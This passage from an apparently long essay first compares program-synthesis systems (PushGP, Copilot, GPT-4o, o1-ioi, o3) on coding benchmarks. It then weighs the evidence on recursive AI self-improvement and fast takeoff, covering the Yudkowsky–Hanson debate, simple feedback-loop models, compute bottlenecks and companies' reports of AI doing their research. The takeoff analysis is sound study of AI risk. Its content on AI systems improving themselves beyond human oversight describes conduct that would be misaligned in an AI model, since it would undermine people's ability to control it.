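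### The same model with different specifications

Copilot's advantage could come from the model or from the English description. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Jose Guadalupe Hernandez and colleagues separated the two by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the PSB2 problems as 200 examples, a description, or both. GPT-4o made 100 attempts at each problem in each form, and PushGP made 100 runs from examples alone. The table shows some of the success counts.

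| Problem | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples only | GPT-4o, description only | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basement | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Mastermind | 0 | 38 | 0 | 80 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Snow Day | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Problems solved, out of 25* | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

With examples only, GPT-4o did slightly worse than PushGP overall. It almost never solved Basement, Fuel Cost or Middle Character this way, but it always solved them when given a description. On Mastermind, however, it had no successes with a description alone, perhaps because the wording was too vague, and 80 when examples were added. PushGP and GPT-4o with both kinds of information solved 23 problems between them.

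The two methods still did not have equal resources. Hernandez and colleagues recommend giving GP as much computing power as a language model uses for training and answering combined, but they left that test for later. They cite an estimate of $4.3 million for training GPT-3, far more than anyone spends on a GP run. However, the training cost is spread over all the model's users, while GP has to start again on each problem.

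These results can't show whether a general model codes better than a specialised one. GPT-4o is newer and more general than the Copilot of 2023, but it solved only 13 problems from descriptions alone, while Copilot solved 20. GPT-4o didn't solve Vector Distance with any prompt, while Copilot solved it in 79 of 100 attempts. A gap that large on such a simple task probably comes from differences in the prompts or the required output format.

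### Problems the models may have seen

PSB1 and PSB2 are public, and many of their problems come from popular websites. A model trained on a solution may reproduce it without solving the problem. GPT-4o's results when given only examples are consistent with this. It succeeded at least 95 times on Fizz Buzz, GCD and Camel Case, which are common exercises, and never on Basement. However, the common exercises may be easier to recognise from examples for other reasons.

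A better check uses problems that appeared after the model's training. In a study cited by Sobania and colleagues, Haoye Tian and colleagues tested a language model on problems from the coding site LeetCode. The model was notably less accurate on problems from 2022, which it had probably not seen, than on those from 2016 to 2020. Copilot's success rates on PSB1 and PSB2 are therefore probably higher than they would be on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty. PushGP has no training data, but researchers have tuned its settings on these benchmarks for years.

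### o1-ioi against o3

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* has the best-known comparison between a specialised system and a general model. OpenAI's researchers took o1, a general reasoning model, and adapted it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. They gave it further reinforcement learning on programming problems and built a procedure for choosing its answers. The result, o1-ioi, worked like this:

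1. **Generate.** The researchers split each problem into its scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. **Group.** The model also wrote 256 test inputs per subtask. Programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into one group.
3. **Rank.** The system scored each program with a learned measure of quality and with its results on the public and generated tests. A group's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each earlier submission from the group.
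4. **Submit.** The system submitted the best program from the best group, rotating among the subtasks and starting with the hardest. The limit was 50 submissions per problem.

At the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With a limit of 10,000 submissions instead of 50, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had written many correct programs that the procedure failed to select.

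The researchers later gave o3 the same problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation, without splitting the problems or grouping the answers. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs.

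Results on simulated Codeforces contests show the contribution of each part of the specialised system:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on coding (o1-ioi) | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
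| An early version of o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 added 541 points, more than half of them from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Moving from o1 to o3 added 1,051 points, almost twice as many, without any of the hand-built procedure.

The comparison shows that a better general model can make a specialised system obsolete within months. It doesn't show that hand-built strategies are useless, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the researchers did not report how o3 would do with o1-ioi's selection procedure. Calling o3 "general" also doesn't mean that it lacked training in programming, since reinforcement learning had improved its programming as well as its other skills.

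Contamination is less of a worry than with PSB1 and PSB2. OpenAI used Codeforces contests from after the training cut-off and searched the training data for the IOI problems, although nobody outside the company could repeat that search.

A later contest result also supports the case for general models. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Interconnects said the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental reasoning model solved the remaining one and chose which answers to submit.

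### Which explanations have evidence

The advantage of specifying programs in natural language has the best evidence, because the GPT-4o experiment changed the specification but not the model. Writing a sentence is also less work than preparing up to 200 examples. This explains why synthesis from examples declined, but not why general models replaced Codex, since Codex also accepted English instructions.

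Scale better explains the shift to general models. OpenAI's 2025 paper cites earlier work in which fairly general models, from 244 million to 137 billion parameters, wrote short Python programs, and performance rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The first Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, with one attempt at each. GPT-4 solved 67% in 2023, but it differed from Codex in more than size, and its training data may have included the exercises.

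Scale alone doesn't favour a general model, because a large code-only model would benefit from it too. A plausible further reason is that a company can afford only a few of the largest training runs, and a model that also does other work will earn more. However, none of these comparisons used general and code-only models trained at equal cost.

There is more evidence that training on code improves a model's other skills than that training on other text improves its code. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere found that adding code to a model's training data raised its scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, compared with training on text alone. In the other direction, OpenAI reported in its 2021 paper on Codex that starting from a model already trained on text made training faster but did not improve the final result. Companies therefore have good reason to include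 code in a general model's training data, but less reason to expect training on other text to make the model write better code.

Programming sometimes needs knowledge of the world. In the Scrabble Score problem, for example, a program must add up the values of a word's letters in the board game. GP researchers supplied a table of the values, while Copilot wrote them out from its training. This knowledge saved people some work but did not make the problem easy, since Copilot succeeded in 35 attempts and PushGP in 31. Larger projects probably depend more on outside knowledge. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave this as the reason GPT-5.3-Codex has general knowledge, but he had no experiment that measured the effect of that knowledge.

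The cost of maintaining separate models is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Two models need two rounds of training, testing and support. heise online's *GPT-5.4* describes the release as a merger of OpenAI's separate lines for reasoning, coding and knowledge work, but no published figures show what the separation cost. Lambert thinks financial pressure could also favour separation. He believes OpenAI made GPT-5 mainly to serve ChatGPT's enormous number of users affordably, which left room for a different model for programmers. OpenAI's decision to bring Codex back in 2025 suggests the balance between merging and separating models can change.

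### What remains specialised

FlashFill is still in Excel. It runs on the user's computer, needs no written instructions and usually responds at once, so a large language model would be a slow and expensive replacement for simple jobs. Compiler developers also still use superoptimisers such as Souper, which looks for optimisations missing from the LLVM compiler and uses a solver to prove them correct. A language model can suggest a faster instruction sequence, but a separate check is needed to establish that it always gives the same answer as the original.

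Speed also keeps small code models in use. An editor's suggestion has to appear before the programmer types the next few words. In 2025, JetBrains, a maker of programming editors, released Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model built for code completion. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, from February 2026, produced over 1,000 tokens per second but scored lower than the full model. OpenAI then recommended that developers use GPT-5.4 instead, so Spark does not show lasting demand for a separate fast model.

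Some open models still specialise in code, partly because they can run on home computers. Bartlett (2026), in *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers*, ran one from Alibaba's Qwen family on a consumer graphics card at 190 tokens per second. The model came last in his first test and tied for first in a retest, so the ranking is weak evidence of its ability.

Search has also returned as a layer around general models, as in AlphaEvolve. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, a system that uses OpenAI's open general model gpt-oss-120b. GenCluster generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits answers in rotation. It reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with a procedure close to the one that o3 had made unnecessary for OpenAI. Hand-built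 search can apparently still make up for a weaker model, given enough computing power to generate the candidates.

Specialised training remains useful in contests too. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines selected problems, artificial training data, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers. It applies this method to the IOI problems of 2025 and 2026.

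Much of the specialisation in everyday tools has moved from the model to the scaffold. Lambert found large differences between coding tools running the same Claude model, though this was his impression from using them, not a controlled test. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that when the coding tool Cursor became Grok Build in late 2026, it kept its own agent software and continued to offer models from several companies.

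## What the evidence says about self-improvement and takeoff

The experiments with self-editing agents were short, and each left much of its system unchanged. People disagree about whether running the self-improvement loop for longer would lead to a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". For decades, people in this debate relied on biology, economics and a few old programs such as EURISKO. By 2026, AI companies had also published figures on how much of their own research AI does.

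### What biological evolution shows

Variation and selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so a similar search on computers might produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. The first is that if blind evolution solved the problem, it can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers could repeat the result. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

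Our existence is poor evidence for that assumption. Even if intelligence evolved on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asked the question would live on a planet where it had. The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, but one predicts that intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten and the other on one in a million. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, theories become more likely in proportion to how many observers they predict, so the first theory becomes 100,000 times as likely as the second. Under the main alternatives, our existence does not favour either theory as long as both predict at least one civilisation, so evidence must come from elsewhere, such as the separate evolution of problem-solving in crows and octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules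 out many of the particular ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but not all of them.

They also estimate the computing power needed to repeat evolution. They assume that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time and that a one-year run simulates a billion years. This gives 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The low end looks a thousand times too low, because their simplest neuron model needs about one operation per second, and running 10²⁵ of them a billion times faster than real time would take 10³⁴. With that correction, the whole run would take 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy put evolution's total at about 10⁴¹ operations.

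The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, one of the largest training runs with a public estimate. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that rate it would reach Cotra's figure in another 20 to 24 years.

A deliberate search could need far less compute than evolution, which kept producing reliably lethal mutations and mostly selected for things other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Grok 4's training compute is about 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for evolution, which falls within that range, so we can't tell from this calculation whether repeating evolution is feasible. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to simulate bodies and an environment.

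Language models reduce the search in some of these ways, since most of their edits produce code that runs. But they learned to do so from text and code written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore not evidence that a search could produce intelligence from scratch.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Chollet

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated self-improvement in blog posts in 2008, later published as a book. Yudkowsky argued that every earlier process of improvement had a core that it barely changed. Natural selection produced better animals but rarely changed how selection works, though sexual reproduction was one of the few exceptions. Scientists improved their tools and methods but not their brains. An AI that could rewrite its entire program would have no fixed core, so he considered past growth a poor guide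 to its progress.

Yudkowsky counted EURISKO as real recursion that was too weak to continue. Its edits came from simple rules rather than an understanding of its own design, so each improvement led to too few others. He expected a more capable system to cross a threshold beyond which improvements would keep producing more. This account fits EURISKO's history, but it is hard to test because Yudkowsky could describe any system that stalls as too weak. A useful test would require specifying the threshold in advance.

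Hanson expected progress to come from accumulating many separate skills, facts and tools. After EURISKO, Lenat spent decades on Cyc, an enormous database of everyday knowledge, and Hanson thought Lenat had drawn the right lesson. On this view, a program that rewrites its own code improves only a small part of what it depends on, while everyone else improves the rest. Hanson still expected very fast growth once machines could do human work, but he expected many organisations to share it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) attributes to him the estimate that the world economy would double in between a month and a year.

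Language models support part of Hanson's view, because their abilities come from a vast amount of human writing, not from self-editing. But one model can hold much of that knowledge and can be run in many copies, which weakens his argument that no single system could have most of the necessary parts.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries provide better tools for further discoveries. Yet a huge increase in researchers and computers has not made it explode. The easier discoveries come first, new researchers need longer training, and large fields are harder to coordinate. When one part of a system speeds up, another part becomes the bottleneck.

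Yudkowsky's partial answer, in his 2013 paper, is that an intelligent system would look for ways around an obstacle. Also, the scientists in Chollet's example can't redesign their brains, and Yudkowsky thought an AI could remove this kind of fixed core. But an AI that can redesign itself still has to wait for experiments and computer chips. Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on how strong the self-improvement loop is after those delays and costs.

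### A simple model of the loop

Suppose a system makes a first gain g, and each gain leads to another that is k times as large. The total is

```
g + gk + gk² + gk³ + …  =  g / (1 − k)     if k is below 1
```

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If that is the first gain and each later gain is k times the one before, then a k of 0.5 gives further gains of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total approaches 2%. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

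| k | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9% | 1,164% | no limit |

After ten rounds, the loops with k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 are less than ten percentage points apart, even though the first is about to stop improving and the second will grow without bound. A short experiment with noisy scores could easily fail to tell them apart.

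Yudkowsky explains k with the first nuclear reactor, where k was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a few of the neutrons were delayed; with the same k and no delayed neutrons, it would have taken a tenth of a second.

For AI, Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" when k is below 1, growth like the world economy's when k is slightly above 1, and an explosion when k is much higher. In his example of a fizzle, returns grow as the logarithm of the effort invested. With base-2 logarithms, 1,000 units of effort return 9.97 units. Reinvesting those raises the return to 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing.

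Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain did not seem to become exponentially harder. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The argument is also about brains, and useful changes to software may be easier or harder to find.

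Some models produce sudden jumps instead of steady growth. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the blogger niplav simulated an AI that searches a grid of possible algorithms. A stronger AI could search a larger area. Sudden jumps appeared in 9 of 14 runs. But niplav generated the grid's values with a method for drawing mountain landscapes, which are much smoother than real program spaces. He later wrote that he no longer endorsed the model much.

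### What the simple model leaves out

The simple model treats k as constant, although it depends on how hard the remaining problems are and on whether the system can recognise an improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, replaces k with a ratio:

```
R  =  χ × a / σ
```

- a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity.
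- χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, review and the training of the next system.
- σ is how much harder further progress becomes after the gain.

If R is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Suppose a gain could raise later productivity by 3%, but only half of that effect survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder. Then R is 0.75 and the gains shrink. If better evaluators allowed 80% of the effect to survive, R would be 1.2, even if the AI's underlying ability stayed the same.

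R can fall again later. As researchers approach the limit of what one kind of system can do, σ rises and the gains shrink. A real explosion could therefore be brief unless someone finds a new approach.

Delay limits how fast the gains can grow. Let τ be the time an improvement takes to make research better. Even with unlimited research effort, an extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ. When R is 1.2, the gain takes at least 3.8τ to double, which is nearly two years if τ is six months.

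Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can have a self-amplifying loop when none of them has one alone. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that laboratory and 0.4 times as large at the other. The combined factor is 1.1. Measuring k inside one company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the industry. Such a loop is closer to Hanson's picture than to a single program rewriting itself.

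Compute can stop the loop as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to exploit them:

```
capability  =  min(A, T) × T
```

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T stays at 10, capability can't exceed 100, however good the algorithms become.

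A loop may also improve only some of the algorithms it depends on. If two processes each use half of the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55%, and even eliminating its compute use entirely would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts that are easy to test, and further progress then has to wait for improvements to the others.

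### Estimating the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort. They infer that tripling the effort eventually triples the efficiency.
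2. Tripling the efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
3. The loop sustains itself if those 7 points are enough to triple research effort again. That requires about 15% more research effort per point.

They then estimate the actual figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. In the simple model, this corresponds to a k of about 0.56, so an initial gain of 1% would eventually grow to about 2.3%.

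This result is fragile because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and because research needs computing power for experiments as well as people's work. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 1.6, a gain of about 3% per point.

Other reasonable choices reverse the result. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using the tenfold figure in step 1 would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their own 9%.

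Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say the loop seems to be getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, two of them say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want companies to publish more data because outsiders do not know, for example, how much of each company's research spending goes on running AI models.

The loop could also run through the economy, with revenue from better AI paying for more chips and research. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. The simulation assumes this automation and does not predict when it will happen.

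### What AI companies report

The most detailed figures are self-reported by companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of their value.

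The fourfold estimate is the median answer from a March poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI has made its research as a whole significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is moving twice as fast.

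These figures can all be roughly right. If AI makes 60% of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, much as one would expect from Chollet's argument.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure measures how much Claude does, not how much faster research has become.

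OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. A chart that Willison reproduced shows daily spending on coding agents for the median OpenAI researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This is strong evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't measure results, and part of the rise could come from a more expensive model.

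Anthropic has also tested models' research judgement. It selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked different models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was good, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The comparison between models suggests that their judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

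### What evolutionary search contributes

Most AI-written code does not come from evolutionary search. When Claude writes code that an engineer reviews and merges, there is no population, archive or selection among scored programs. Growth in AI-written code is therefore very little evidence about whether the methods behind AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine will lead to takeoff.

One of Anthropic's regular tests is much closer to such a search. Claude receives code that trains a small model. It repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and measures the time, while checks make sure that the code still works. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The improvement came mainly from better models, since the task stayed the same. Anthropic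 warns that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement and that the figures do not represent real training speed-ups.

AlphaEvolve's saving is a better guide to what search has contributed to real training. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1% saving equals about three days of normal progress. This estimate is too low for search as a whole, because AlphaEvolve has also improved Google's chips and data centres, and companies probably don't publish all their results. Still, the public evidence suggests that evolutionary search is useful in AI research and accounts for a small part of its speed.

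### Where the sides part

The sides can accept all these measurements and still disagree about whether gains compound. Rapid progress in 2026 is consistent with both Yudkowsky's threshold and Hanson's gradual accumulation. As Burtsev points out, progress can be fast without compounding if companies keep adding people and chips. It can also compound for some time before anyone notices. A better test would hold people and compute fixed, give researchers successive generations of models, and measure whether each generation speeds up the development of the next by more than the previous one did. The frozen-editor test in *Hyperagents* was a small experiment of this kind, but it did not measure whether the skill kept growing.

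They also disagree about whether an evaluator can score research judgement. For *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". A computer can time a new routine in seconds, but learning whether a research direction was worthwhile may take months, and usually nobody tries the alternative for comparison.

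Anthropic argues that paradigm-changing ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which AI can increasingly do. It also suggests that research taste may be a skill that models acquire like any other. Its best example is a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

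Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more optimistic than Yang. He told Schlak that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He is a founder of Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

The remaining disagreement is about whether scaffold changes can replace training. This matters mostly because an agent can edit its scaffold and test the result within hours or days, whereas developing a new base model usually takes months. Under Burtsev's formula with an R of 1.2, an extra gain would double in just under four weeks with a one-week cycle, but in nearly two years with a six-month cycle. The evidence so far suggests that scaffold changes can't replace training for long. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's crude starting agent improved slightly more from a better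 base model than from 80 rounds of editing its scaffold.
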